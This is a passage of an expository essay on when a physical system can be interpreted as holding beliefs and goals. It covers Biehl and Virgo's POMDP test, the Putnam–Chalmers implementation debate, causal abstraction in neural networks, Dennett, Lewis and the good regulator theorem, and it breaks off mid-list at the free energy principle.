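Suppose the machine starts at 0.05, where it outputs action 1. If input 1 arrives, the formula moves the machine to 0.239, where it outputs action 2. If input 2 arrives next, the machine moves to 0.109, where it outputs action 1 again.

We can derive the first of these moves from the table. Before the input, the probability that the hidden state will be 1 after action 1 is

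0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.485.

Input 1 has a probability of 0.2 if the new hidden state is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2, so Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.485) / (0.2 × 0.485 + 0.6 × 0.515) = 0.097 / 0.406 ≈ 0.239.

With m in place of 0.05, the same steps give (0.1 − 0.06m) / (0.4 + 0.12m), which is the machine's formula in another form. The agreement therefore holds for every state below the switch. Biehl and Virgo describe the full result as "tedious to check but true".

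The payoffs used to judge the outputs are costs, although Biehl and Virgo call them rewards. m = 1 represents certainty that the hidden state is 1, where action 1 has a payoff of 4 and action 2 has a payoff of 0. The machine outputs action 2 there, which is the better action if the payoffs are costs. If they were rewards, action 1 would be better, even counting future payoffs. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (Sondik, 1978) states its problem in terms of discounted costs. Hansen's table also labels the payoffs as rewards, but the values he calculates fit only costs.

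With the signs reversed, action 1 has a reward of −4 in hidden state 1 and 4 in hidden state 2, and action 2 has rewards of 0 and 3. The discount factor is 0.9. The Bellman equation then compares the two actions at m = 0.05 as follows:

| | Immediate reward | Discounted future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3.60 | 15.41 | 19.01 |
| Action 2 | 2.85 | 15.73 | 18.58 |

The value 15.41 comes from the two inputs that might follow action 1. Input 1 has probability 0.406 and leads to the belief 0.239, whose optimal value is 17.95. Input 2 has probability 0.594 and leads to the belief 0.653, whose optimal value is 16.55. The weighted average is 17.12, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 15.41. Expected future reward is slightly lower after action 1, partly because the action makes hidden state 1, the less rewarding one, more likely at the next step. At m = 0.05, its higher immediate reward outweighs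 this. If only the immediate reward counted, action 1 would be better for every m below 0.2. Including future rewards lowers that threshold to about 0.164.

That still differs from 0.1188, apparently because of a slip in copying the problem's data. Under action 1, hidden state 1 stays 1 with probability 0.8 in Hansen's version but 0.2 in Biehl and Virgo's table. With Hansen's figures, the switch is at about 0.119. All three outputs in the run above are optimal with either switch. But if input 2 had arrived at both steps, the machine would have reached about 0.127 and output action 2, when action 1 is better according to the printed table. Strictly speaking, then, the printed machine does not solve the printed problem. It would if its switch were moved to 0.164 and the payoffs were treated as costs, so the example still proves that such machines exist.

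### A goal that exists only in the interpretation

The goal, like the hidden states, need exist only as part of the observer's interpretation. Sondik's machine receives only the inputs 1 and 2, never a reward, and no part of its state records how well it is doing. The rewards belong to the POMDP that the observer attributes to the machine, and the test uses them only to determine which output counts as best.

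The effects of actions can also be imaginary. Suppose a thermostat solves a POMDP in which switching on the boiler tends to warm the room, and someone cuts the wire to the boiler. The thermostat still meets the definition, because its internal dynamics and outputs are the same functions as before. Its attributed beliefs are now wrong, since they still assume that the boiler warms the room, and its actions have no effect. But the definition only requires the actions to be the best ones according to the attributed model, and they still are.

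Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine without outputs can satisfy the first condition under a model in which its state influences the hidden world. The actions attributed to such a machine "remain confined to the interpretation". The second condition is stricter because it identifies the attributed actions with the machine's outputs, though it still doesn't require those outputs to be connected to anything.

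### What the definition excludes

Biehl and Virgo adopted their assumptions to be precise, and don't defend them as realistic descriptions of living things. They suspect that different assumptions would lead to other notions of an agent. Each assumption excludes some systems that people would ordinarily treat as agents.

This interpretation requires exact updating, but a digital computer stores a limited number of digits. A program that runs Sondik's machine and rounds m to three decimal places will usually get a value slightly different from the exact posterior. It then fails to fit the interpretation, however small the error.

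Exact updating also excludes machines that act perfectly without keeping track of beliefs. In the corrected version of Sondik's machine, action 2 always follows action 1. After action 2, input 1 leads to action 2 again and input 2 leads to action 1. A two-state machine can follow this pattern, and if it starts in the matching state, it will always give the same outputs as the belief-tracking machine. But it can't represent the same beliefs, because after action 1 both inputs take it to the same state, whereas Bayes' rule requires a belief of at most 0.25 after input 1 and more than 0.6 after input 2.

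Hansen found an optimal controller with just three states for Sondik's original problem, and he considered it an advantage that such a controller does not have to maintain a belief state while it runs. Although the controller acts optimally, it does not solve the problem in Biehl and Virgo's sense. This controller and one that does maintain a belief state are a small, exact example of Stich's robots Ruth and Sally, which behave alike but work differently inside. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead interprets only externally observable behaviour.

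**Discrete time.** The machine takes one input per step, but a metal strip bends continuously, so an observer must first divide time into steps. A poor division can make a consistent system fail to meet the definition. Suppose an observer checks the difference counter only after every second input and records only the later one. If the counter starts at 0 and the recorded input is +1, it ends at 2 if the missed input was +1, or at 0 if it was −1. These states stand for beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, but the definition allows only one posterior for each recorded input. The observer would have to treat each pair of inputs as a single input to restore consistency.

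A Moore machine's state fixes its output, so it cannot choose at random when it acts. This does not hurt an agent with perfect memory, because a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and inputs always has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each belief. An agent without memory may need to randomise. For example, a lock might open when someone presses the left button and then the right one. An agent that remembers nothing and always sees the same thing will eventually open the lock if it presses buttons at random, but never will if its choice is fixed, because it will press the same button every time. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) gives a family of problems in which the agent always receives the same sensor value and the best policy without memory gives each of the K possible actions some probability.

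A random transition could partly replace a coin flip by sending the machine to one of two states with different outputs. But if both states stood for the same belief, the machine would still violate the second condition. π* is a function from beliefs to actions, so it gives only one action for each belief, even when two actions are equally good.

The most obvious objection to requiring full optimality is that real agents, such as people, animals and chess computers, often choose badly by their own standards. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, one suboptimal output in one state rules out the interpretation, even if the machine never reaches that state in practice.

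The definition allows mistakes that come from a false model. A driver who takes the wrong road because the map is out of date may still reason and choose perfectly well given that map, and a machine like this can satisfy the definition. A machine that acts like a driver who knows the way but absent-mindedly takes the wrong turning cannot satisfy it, so long as the observer holds the goal fixed.

An observer might reply that the second driver wanted to go somewhere else. Observers can often explain an apparent mistake by assuming a different goal. For example, a thermostat might leave the boiler off when it believes with probability 0.8 that the room is cold. This is a mistake if the reward is 1 for heating a cold room and −2 for heating a warm one. But if the reward for heating a warm room is −5, the expected reward of switching the boiler on is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so leaving it off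 is correct.

The move has limits. Suppose the thermostat switches the boiler on at a belief of 0.5, off at 0.8 and on again at 0.94, in a model where heating has no effect on the room. The advantage of "on" over "off" then changes linearly with the belief, so if "on" is at least as good at both 0.5 and 0.94, it must be at least as good at 0.8. All three outputs can therefore be optimal only if the rewards make the two actions equally good at every belief. An observer who finds this thermostat can look for a different model or different beliefs, or give up the interpretation.

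Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, the observer cannot say that the thermostat wants to keep the room warm without wasting fuel but sometimes gets it wrong. A bad choice is either a good choice for some other goal or evidence against the whole interpretation. Dennett's strategy allows such mistakes because it tolerates imperfect rationality. McGregor and colleagues' later framework, which works from behaviour, also allows some forms of bounded rationality.

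## How many interpretations does one system allow, and what could choose among them?

All of these definitions leave an observer free to explain away a thermostat's odd choice by attributing a different goal to it. The consistency test applies to one interpretation at a time and does not limit how many can pass, and for every machine infinitely many do.

### Interpretations that cost nothing

A trivial interpretation assigns the same belief to every state. Suppose an observer says that a stone believes, with probability 0.3, that it rained in Paris on 1 January 1900, and gives the stone a model in which that rain is unrelated to anything that happens to the stone. No input is evidence about the rain, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.3. Every state of the stone represents this same belief, so any transition between states is consistent with Bayes' rule. The interpretation would work equally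 well with a probability of 0.4 or a different city.

Some machines have only trivial interpretations. Virgo and colleagues prove this for any finite machine in which every input can lead from every state to every state. Whatever state such a machine is in, its belief must treat at least one input as possible. That input could lead to any state, and all the states it could lead to must represent the same posterior, so every state represents the same belief. One example is a thermostat contact so loose that it might end up open or closed after any input, from either position, even if it ends up in the correct position 99 times in 100.

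That thermostat isn't an agent under Biehl and Virgo's definition either. The optimal policy gives one action for each belief, so a machine with a single belief must always produce the same output, but this thermostat switches the boiler on and off.

Deterministic machines are at the opposite extreme, because every one of them solves some POMDP. One example is a lamp whose button turns it on and off at alternate presses. An observer can invent a hidden flag and attribute to the lamp a model in which each press flips the flag up or down. The observer interprets the lamp as certain that the flag is up when the lamp is lit and down when it is dark, and attributes a reward of 1 for being lit while the flag is up or dark while it is down, and 0 otherwise. Under this interpretation, the lamp's beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires and its output is always optimal.

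This recipe works for any deterministic machine. The hidden state is a copy of the machine's own state, the copy changes in the model exactly as the machine does, and the reward is given for whatever the machine does in each state. Dennett's example of a lectern interpreted as wanting to stay where it is uses the same trick. The fact that a deterministic machine solves some POMDP therefore means very little, but an observer can use the test to learn which particular POMDPs fit.

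### One counter, many reasoners

The difference counter fits a whole family of interpretations. The earlier one used sources that give +1 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Now let the two probabilities be p and 1 − p. An input of +1 multiplies the odds by r = p / (1 − p), and an input of −1 divides them by r. If the observer gives state 0 odds of c to 1 in favour of the first source, state k must have odds of

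c × r^k to 1.

Any positive numbers c and r will do. Here are five readings of one counter in one physical state, k = 2:

| Odds at state 0 (c) | Ratio (r) | Chance that the first source gives +1 | Belief in the first source at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 1/9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is a trivial interpretation, since a ratio of 1 means that the inputs carry no information about the source.

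Some interpretations don't fit the counter. Suppose an observer tries to interpret it as weighing the hypothesis that a source gives +1 with probability 3/4 against the hypothesis that the source is a fair coin. An input of +1 should multiply the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and an input of −1 should halve them, so one of each should leave the odds at three-quarters of their old value. But these two inputs return the counter to its starting state, which must represent the same odds as before. The interpretation therefore works only if it treats the counter as already certain of one hypothesis.

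Goals add more freedom. Let the counter switch on a boiler at 2 and above, and let "first source" mean a cold room. Suppose that the boiler has no effect on the room in the attributed model, and that the reward is 1 for heating a cold room, −x for heating a warm one and 0 for leaving the boiler off. Heating is then best whenever the odds of a cold room are above x, so the outputs are optimal if

c × r < x < c × r².

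With c = 1 and r = 9, an x of 50 fits. On that reading, the counter at 2 is almost sure that the room is cold, and it is so averse to wasting fuel that it had to be that sure before acting. With c = 1/9 and r = 3, an x of 0.5 fits. On this reading, the counter at 2 is evenly undecided but minds waste much less. The counter's outputs and internal dynamics are the same under both readings.

### A machine that only records

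The difference counter can't support some models because it doesn't record the order or number of its inputs. Different input histories can therefore end in the same state, and those that do must share a belief. A machine that recorded its full input history would not have this constraint.

Consider a machine whose state is simply the list of all its inputs so far. Each new input goes on the end. An observer can interpret it as reasoning about anything, from any prior and under any model, as follows:

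1. Choose the hidden facts, the prior and the model.
2. Let the empty list stand for the prior.
3. Let each longer list stand for the belief that Bayes' rule gives when it updates the belief of the list without its last entry on that entry. If the entry was subjectively impossible, choose any belief.

These instructions never conflict, because the machine can reach each list by only one route, from one shorter list and by one input. Every transition fits Bayes' rule because the observer built the map that way.

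As a record of the two original sources, the list +1, +1, −1 represents a belief of 0.75 in the first. The list can also be used to compare the 3/4 source with a fair coin, which the counter could not do, and it then represents a belief of about 0.53 in the 3/4 source. Another observer may treat the entries as leaks from a polling station and interpret the list as a reasoned belief about who will win an election, even though the machine only records entries.

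Virgo and colleagues describe a milder case. Their machine with two separate counts, i and j, can inherit any interpretation of the difference counter, because i − j gives the difference counter's state. State (3, 1) means a 0.9 belief in the first source under the inherited interpretation, and an average estimate of 3/4 under the coin-bias interpretation. A recording machine can inherit interpretations from every deterministic machine with a fixed starting state, because its list of inputs determines the state that machine would have reached.

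A real till roll has a finite length. If it records 100 entries and ignores the rest, its state stays the same when the belief should change, and the interpretation fails as it did for the counter that stopped at 2. The observer can avoid this by adopting a new model in which, after the hundredth input, the hidden fact stays fixed and the source becomes a fair coin. Later inputs then carry no information, so a full roll may ignore them. This model is contrived, but the definition allows it.

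### Rocks, walls and automata

An older dispute about computation involved a construction similar to the recording machine. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton. If having a mind only required implementing the right automaton, a rock would have a mind. Putnam concluded that computation could not be the foundation for a theory of the mind.

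Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof for automata without inputs. It goes roughly like this:

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. An object implements an automaton over some period if an observer can group its physical states so that the groups cause one another in the order of the automaton's states.
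3. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between A and B. Call all the physical states of the rock in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and those in the other minutes "B".
4. By the first premise, the two groups do not overlap. The rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does.

The same grouping works for any object, any automaton of this kind and any period.

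Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim without a proof. He said that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would implement every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, but that a deeper problem would remain. Anything can serve as a 0 or a 1 if someone treats it that way, whereas a carburettor can't be made out of pigeons, because it has to produce certain physical effects.

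Chalmers objects to Putnam that the mapping has to hold for what the object would have done in other circumstances as well as for what it did. If a lorry had passed at 12:03, the rock would have entered some other physical state, which might belong to neither group. Putnam did argue that being in A determines the move to B, but his argument takes for granted the conditions around the rock during the later minute. The grouping also leaves out states that the run never visits, so if the automaton has a further rule that C leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to it. Putnam matched only one run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace, rather than the whole automaton. Chrisley, in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, likewise objects that Putnam's notion of causation is too weak.

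Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that a trace is enough, because what a system would have done in other circumstances can't affect what it experiences now. This may be a good point about consciousness, but it is a weaker objection to an account of belief updating, because a system that would have ended in the same state whatever the evidence has not responded to evidence.

The consistency equation already includes Chalmers's demand. It covers every state and every transition with positive probability, whether or not it ever occurs, so a seven-minute run supplies only a few of the facts the observer needs. The observer must also model the lorry, either as an input or as a source of randomness in the rock's transitions. If it is a source of randomness, all the states that might follow from the same state and input must stand for the same belief. The equation is less strict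 than Chalmers's demand in one respect, since it exempts subjectively impossible inputs. An observer who treats the lorry as an input, and interprets the rock as certain that no lorry will come, need not account for what happens when one does.

Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument himself by adding simple parts to the rock. One is a clock, which goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it. Another is a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. A third is an input memory, which enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs and is therefore the recording machine described above.

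| Part | What it helps to implement, according to Chalmers | What beliefs the consistency equation lets it have |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | With a dial, every automaton without inputs | Beliefs that change with time but never in response to an input |
| Dial | The automaton's states that the actual run does not reach | A different belief at each setting, which no input can change |
| Input memory | With a dial, every automaton whose outputs match the object's | Beliefs from any prior under any model |

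The entry for the clock follows because the clock has only one next state. That state would have to represent both the posterior after cool air and the posterior after warm air, which are equal only if the air provides no evidence. So a clock and a dial are not enough for learning, although they are enough for every automaton without inputs. An input memory defeats both tests.

Chalmers found this last result counterintuitive but accepted it. For example, suppose one automaton outputs zero at every step, while another goes through a long computation to test whether its input is prime and then outputs zero whatever the answer. If the first automaton is given a dial and an input memory, it implements the second.

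Chalmers responded by requiring the state to have internal structure. In his "combinatorial state automaton", the state is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the object and change in the right way for every combination of states the others could be in. This makes fakes enormous, because each component has to store everything that all the components held one step earlier. A fake with three components triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. Chalmers admits that these fakes still meet the requirement in principle and that he does not know exactly which further condition would exclude them.

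We could apply the same remedy to the consistency test by requiring separate parts of the machine to represent beliefs about separate facts. A till roll would fail this test, but so would many good reasoners, because beliefs about separate facts are not always independent. If two rooms share a boiler, evidence that one is cold is also evidence about the other, so a belief about both rooms includes how their temperatures are related as well as a belief about each.

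Even where the remedy works, it can leave more than one interpretation. Shagrir asks whether any theory of implementation can stop one object from implementing several automata at once, each of which might be sufficient for a different mind. Chalmers is content to say that minds belong to pairs of a system and an automaton. Virgo and colleagues' "reasoner" similarly pairs a machine with an interpretation. Against Searle, Chalmers holds that an observer may choose among the true descriptions of an object but doesn't determine which ones are true.

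### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a version of this problem when they ask which algorithm a network uses. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and a map between its variables and the network's internal activity. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces part of its activity with the corresponding activity from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This goes well beyond matching a trace, because it tests how the network behaves when its activity is altered.

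Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the method still accepts nearly everything if the map may take any form. They show that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, given four further assumptions: the possible inputs form a countable set, every layer can give rise to every output, the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and every layer keeps all inputs distinct. The last assumption makes each layer an input memory in Chalmers's sense.

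They also trained such maps. One task was to complete a sentence in which two people are together and one gives something to the other, so the right answer is the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm determined the order of the names and used it to choose the answer. With a flexible enough map, this algorithm matched language models perfectly, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task at all. Linear maps, the usual choice, came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model.

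When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on some names and tested it on others, it scored badly, and they suggest that success on new cases should count when judging a map. This is a sensible check on a map fitted to examples, but it would not rule out the recording machine's interpretation, which comes from a rule that covers every possible list in advance.

### Richer ties to the world

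Dennett expected a thermostat to allow fewer rival interpretations as it became more complicated. In his example, it gets an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without being altered, until one interpretation is "practically (but never in principle)" the only one left. Dennett borrows McCarthy's comparison with coded messages, which are less likely to have two unrelated decipherings the longer they are.

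The difference counter shows that this is partly right. Suppose seeing someone shiver raises the count by 2, while cool air raises it by 1 and warm air lowers it by 1. If cool air multiplies the odds of a cold room by r, shivering must multiply them by r², because a shiver followed by two steps of warm air returns the counter to where it started. The wiring therefore fixes the relative weight of the two kinds of evidence, but not r itself.

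Interpretations are constrained when different inputs lead to the same state, and a more complicated machine need not have more of these shared states. The two-count machine stores more than the difference counter, yet it allows all of the counter's readings and others besides. The recording machine stores the most and allows the most readings. McCarthy's comparison also fails here. A key as long as the message can turn it into any text of that length, and the map for a recording machine is such a key, because it has a separate entry for every list.

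A system's internal wiring cannot determine what its beliefs are about, either. The hidden possibilities are only labels in the consistency equation, so an observer can replace "cold" and "warm" with "tank low" and "tank full" throughout without changing any numbers. Dennett looks to the system's surroundings instead, saying that the thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is fastened to that boiler. He also accepts that two interpretations might work about equally well for the same person, though he considers radically different ones a negligible worry for creatures as complex as people.

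### Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked how someone who knew everything about a man called Karl as a physical system could determine his beliefs. This knowledge includes the masses and charges of his particles, the fields around them, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him under other conditions. It is more than any consistency test requires. If it leaves Karl's beliefs undetermined, there are no further physical facts about him that could settle them.

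So Lewis added principles. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational, which for Lewis means that he does what best serves his desires given his beliefs. Another, the principle of charity, is that Karl should believe and want what we would if we had lived his life and had his evidence. We therefore assume that he shares our basic values and our general method of learning from experience. Other principles connect his beliefs and desires to what he says.

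Rationality alone cannot choose between the confident and undecided readings of the boiler counter, since its outputs are optimal under both. Charity helps more. Someone with no evidence about a room would probably start from even odds, which suggests c = 1, and it would be strange to dislike wasting fuel 50 times as much as one likes a warm room.

But charity presupposes a system rather like us. It is hard to say what we would believe if we had never received anything but +1s and −1s. And if a system had alien values, charity would lead the observer away from the correct interpretation and towards a more human one, and no physical fact would reveal the mistake.

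Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later decided that he had put the problem "in an unduly individualistic way", and that facts about others of Karl's kind matter too. That helps with people, who have an obvious kind. A thermostat, however, is also a switch and a strip of metal, so an observer must choose which kind it belongs to before using facts about others of that kind to interpret it.

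W. V. Quine had already argued that outsiders can never find a uniquely correct account of what a speaker means and believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the problem from Quine through Donald Davidson to Lewis and Dennett.

### Simplicity

The natural objection to interpreting the till roll as having beliefs about an election is that all the inference happens in the interpretation map. To find out what a list stands for, the observer has to do the whole Bayesian calculation, whereas for the difference counter they only have to raise a number to a power. A preference for simple maps and models would favour the counter. It would also rule out the source that becomes a fair coin after exactly 100 inputs.

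Simplicity alone is not enough, though, because the simplest interpretation is a trivial one. The observer has to weigh simplicity against something else, such as how much the beliefs vary or how well they explain the outputs, and must decide how much weight to give each. Sutter and colleagues could not find a principled way to do this for neural networks. They were inclined to trust the linear maps, whose success roughly followed the network's own progress in training, but said they could not turn this intuition into an argument. An earlier debate about how complex the tools for reading information out of a network may be also ended without agreement.

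Observers can also disagree about what counts as simple. For the counter, r = 2 gives the simple fractions 2/3 and 1/3 as probabilities. An observer who works with logarithms of odds, as many statisticians do, would prefer r = e, or about 2.718, because state k then stands for log odds of exactly k when c = 1. The probabilities are then roughly 0.731 and 0.269, which look arbitrary to anyone who thinks in fractions. Chalmers raises a similar doubt about dismissing Putnam's groups of states as unnatural. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could exclude those groups, and without one, whether a system has a mind would not be an objective matter.

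### Design and selection

In a footnote, Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that a device's history might single out one interpretation, because its designer intended it or evolution selected for it. Dennett also appeals to design and evolution to explain why the intentional stance works. On his account, the thermostat's makers built it to be easy to understand in this way, and evolution shaped people to believe and want mostly what they ought to.

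A system's history can distinguish cases that its dynamics can't. A shopkeeper might install a difference counter at the door that adds 1 when someone comes in and subtracts 1 when someone leaves, to know how many people are inside. A statistician might build an identical counter to weigh two sources. On the historical criterion, only the statistician's counter has beliefs about sources. The drawback is that nobody could discover this by examining the counters, even if they knew the dynamics completely, and that a third counter that came together by accident would have no beliefs at all.

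Designers' intentions are also less useful than they seem for choosing among interpretations. Kalman designed his filter to minimise error. If the designer's purpose settles the interpretation, the filter was not a reasoner until someone else interpreted it as one.

Natural selection acts on what organisms do, so it cannot favour one reading over another if both give the same outputs. All readings of the boiler counter that satisfy c × r < x < c × r² give the same outputs. If thermostats had evolved, those that switched on at 2 might have outlasted those that switched on at 1 or 3, but this would not show whether the survivors were confident and averse to waste or undecided and keen on warmth. An observer could try to choose between these readings by asking how often cool air meant a cold room where those thermostats operated, which would make the choice depend on the system's surroundings.

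## Must the attributed beliefs match the system's real surroundings?

The consistency test depends only on the rule by which the system's own states change, not on facts about its surroundings, such as how often cool air really meant a cold room. The attributed world may therefore be imaginary, and consistent beliefs may be false. On an opposing view, a thermostat's states are about temperature only because it hangs in a room that it measures and heats, and beliefs in general get their content from the environment a system actually deals with.

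Both views have an awkward consequence. If the surroundings don't matter to what a system believes, nothing makes the thermostat's beliefs be about this room, or about rooms at all. If they do matter, it is hard to see how the system could be wrong, since each state would be about whatever usually occurs with it.

### What a successful regulator believes

The opposing view has roots in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps something within bounds, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. By "model" they meant roughly a simplified copy, in which each state of the regulated system maps to a state of the regulator and the regulator's states change as the system's do. They concluded that anyone designing a regulator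 must first build a model.

Virgo and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on regulators, point out that the old theorem doesn't prove what its title claims, because it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their jobs with apparently no model of anything. The new theorem covers every good regulator, but it requires only that an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment, not that the regulator is a copy of anything.

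Consider a thermostat with two states, "on" and "off", in a room whose temperature is 1, 2, 3 or 4. At each step the thermostat acts first. "On" raises the temperature by 1 and "off" lowers it by 1, except that the room can't go above 4 or below 1. The sensor then reads the new temperature, and a reading of 3 or more switches the thermostat off, while a lower one switches it on. This fixes what follows from each combination of thermostat and room:

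| Now | Next |
|---|---|
| on, 1 | on, 2 |
| on, 2 | off, 3 |
| on, 3 | off, 4 |
| on, 4 | off, 4 |
| off, 1 | on, 1 |
| off, 2 | on, 1 |
| off, 3 | on, 2 |
| off, 4 | off, 3 |

The good set contains the joint states that count as success. The observer chooses this set, and it may concern the environment, the agent or both, so an animal keeping its own body warm also fits the definition. In this example, the good set is every joint state in which the temperature is 2 or 3.

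The system and its environment can start in the good set and later leave it. For example, from (on, 3) the room goes to 4, and from (off, 2) it goes to 1. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. The only regulating set in this example consists of (on, 2) and (off, 3), which lead to each other. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

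A belief here is a list, without probabilities, of the environment states that the agent has not ruled out, as in the example of the detective. For each state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. "On" occurs only with 2, so it carries the belief "it is 2", and "off" carries the belief "it is 3".

These beliefs update correctly. If the room is at 2 and the thermostat heats it, the room must go to 3. The sensor then reads 3 and the thermostat switches to its off state, which represents 3. Any other reading would be subjectively impossible, so correct updating doesn't constrain how the thermostat responds to it.

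### Why this always works

The key lemma is that the agent and its environment never leave a set of joint states if and only if the beliefs read off from that set update consistently. Beliefs update consistently when the agent's new belief includes every environment state that is possible given its old belief, its action and the new reading. The new belief may also include other states, because the agent is allowed to forget.

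Suppose first that the pair never leaves the set. Take any agent state and any environment state on its list. This pair is in the set. The agent acts, the environment changes and sends a reading, and the agent moves to a new state. The new pair is still in the set, so the new environment state is on the list for the agent's new state. This holds for every environment state on the old list, so the new belief includes every environment state that is still possible.

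Suppose instead that the beliefs update consistently, and start from any pair in the set. The environment's present state is on the agent's list. Its next state is compatible with the action and the reading, so a consistent update must put it on the agent's new list, which means that the new pair is also in the set.

The theorem also gives the agent a goal. In each of its states, the agent "wants" the environment to be in one of the states that the good set pairs with that agent state. A regulating set lies inside the good set, so every environment state the agent considers possible is one it wants. A good regulator therefore always believes that it is succeeding, and acts so that it will still believe this at the next step.

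If the good set also includes a temperature of 4, the observer can use a regulating set made up of (on, 2), (off, 3) and (off, 4), in which "off" means "3 or 4". From there, cooling followed by a reading of 3 proves that the room is at 3, but the thermostat stays off, which still means only "3 or 4", so it has forgotten information it didn't need. The observer can also choose other regulating sets, which give the thermostat other beliefs.

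### How the theorem connects the two views

Beliefs obtained in this way are true as long as the pair started inside the regulating set, because the room's actual temperature is then always on the thermostat's list. They can be false outside that set. If the pair starts at (on, 1), the thermostat believes that the room is at 2 when the room is at 1. One step later the room is at 2. This particular thermostat reaches its regulating set within two steps from any start, but the definition doesn't require that.

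A change in the room can remove the regulating set even if the thermostat stays the same. Suppose the sensor lags and reports the temperature from before the latest change. Starting from (on, 2), the room warms to 3 while the sensor still reads 2, so the heating stays on and the room reaches 4. The thermostat then switches the heating off, but the lag also delays switching it back on, so the room falls to 1 before the heating has any effect. The temperature keeps swinging between 1 and 4, and no part of the original good set is safe.

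As with the cut boiler wire, the thermostat's own rule is unchanged, so an observer who models a room with a prompt sensor can still consistently take "on" to mean 2 and "off" to mean 3. Virgo and colleagues allow this, because their theorem requires only that the agent would regulate the environment if placed in it, and that environment may be imaginary. The real surroundings therefore supply one possible interpretation, but an observer may choose a simpler one.

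### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues also apply the theorem to a doorstop. If it holds the door open, a regulating set exists, so the doorstop has a model of its environment. The model may be as complicated as the building and the people in it. But the doorstop has only one state, so it can hold only one belief, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. If that is true now, it will be true at the next step, so the belief never has to change.

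This interpretation is trivial, and Virgo and colleagues don't recommend taking it seriously. They use it to explain the agents that seemed to have no model. These agents do have one, but it may be trivial or nearly so. This means that having a model no longer distinguishes minds from objects such as doorstops, and Conant and Ashby's advice to designers no longer follows. The important question is how much the beliefs vary with the agent's state. Virgo and colleagues suspect that this depends on how closely agent and environment are intertwined, but they don't yet have a measure of it.

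### Controllers that stop looking

The internal model principle, which dates from the 1970s, is control engineers' version of Conant and Ashby's claim. For example, a mount that keeps a camera level on a ship rolling in a regular swell has to keep moving even when the camera is perfectly level and there is no error left to correct. The mount must therefore generate the rhythm of the swell itself.

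Baltieri and colleagues restate the principle and spell out its assumptions. The environment produces disturbances and receives no influence in return. The controller observes the whole state of the plant, the system it controls. From any starting point, the environment, plant and controller together eventually reach the target states and stay there. Once they are there, the controller's changes no longer depend on what it observes.

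The controller is therefore a simplified copy of the whole arrangement, including itself. The traditional conclusion that it copies the environment also requires each state of the environment to occur with exactly one state of everything else. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. They also doubt that controllers generally stop depending on their observations. If the plant is noisy and the target allows some margin for error, the controller must keep reacting to stay within that margin.

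To turn such a copy into beliefs, they run the map backwards. Each controller state stands for the set of states that the map sends to it, so one state of the camera mount might mean "the ship is at the top of its roll". These sets change consistently, but they never overlap, and observations never affect them. The thermostat behaves this way inside its regulating set. "On" always leads to "off" and back again because each belief allows only one possible reading, so a clock could do the same job as long as nothing disturbed the room, such as someone opening a window.

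The good regulator theorem allows for partial observation and for a controller that keeps observing. It also covers agents whose beliefs depend on what they observe, such as the detective.

### The free energy principle

Both of these results start from success at a task. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from mere persistence. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, claim that any "thing" that reaches a certain kind of steady state can be construed as performing an elementary sort of Bayesian inference. The derivation goes roughly like this:

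1. Describe the system and its surroundings together as one randomly disturbed process, and assume that the long-run probability of each joint state settles down. This is the steady state. The surprisal of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability, so rare states have high surprisal.
2. Divide the variables into internal, external and blanket variables. The blanket consists of sensory variables, which the internal ones do not influence directly, and active variables, which the external ones do not influence directly.
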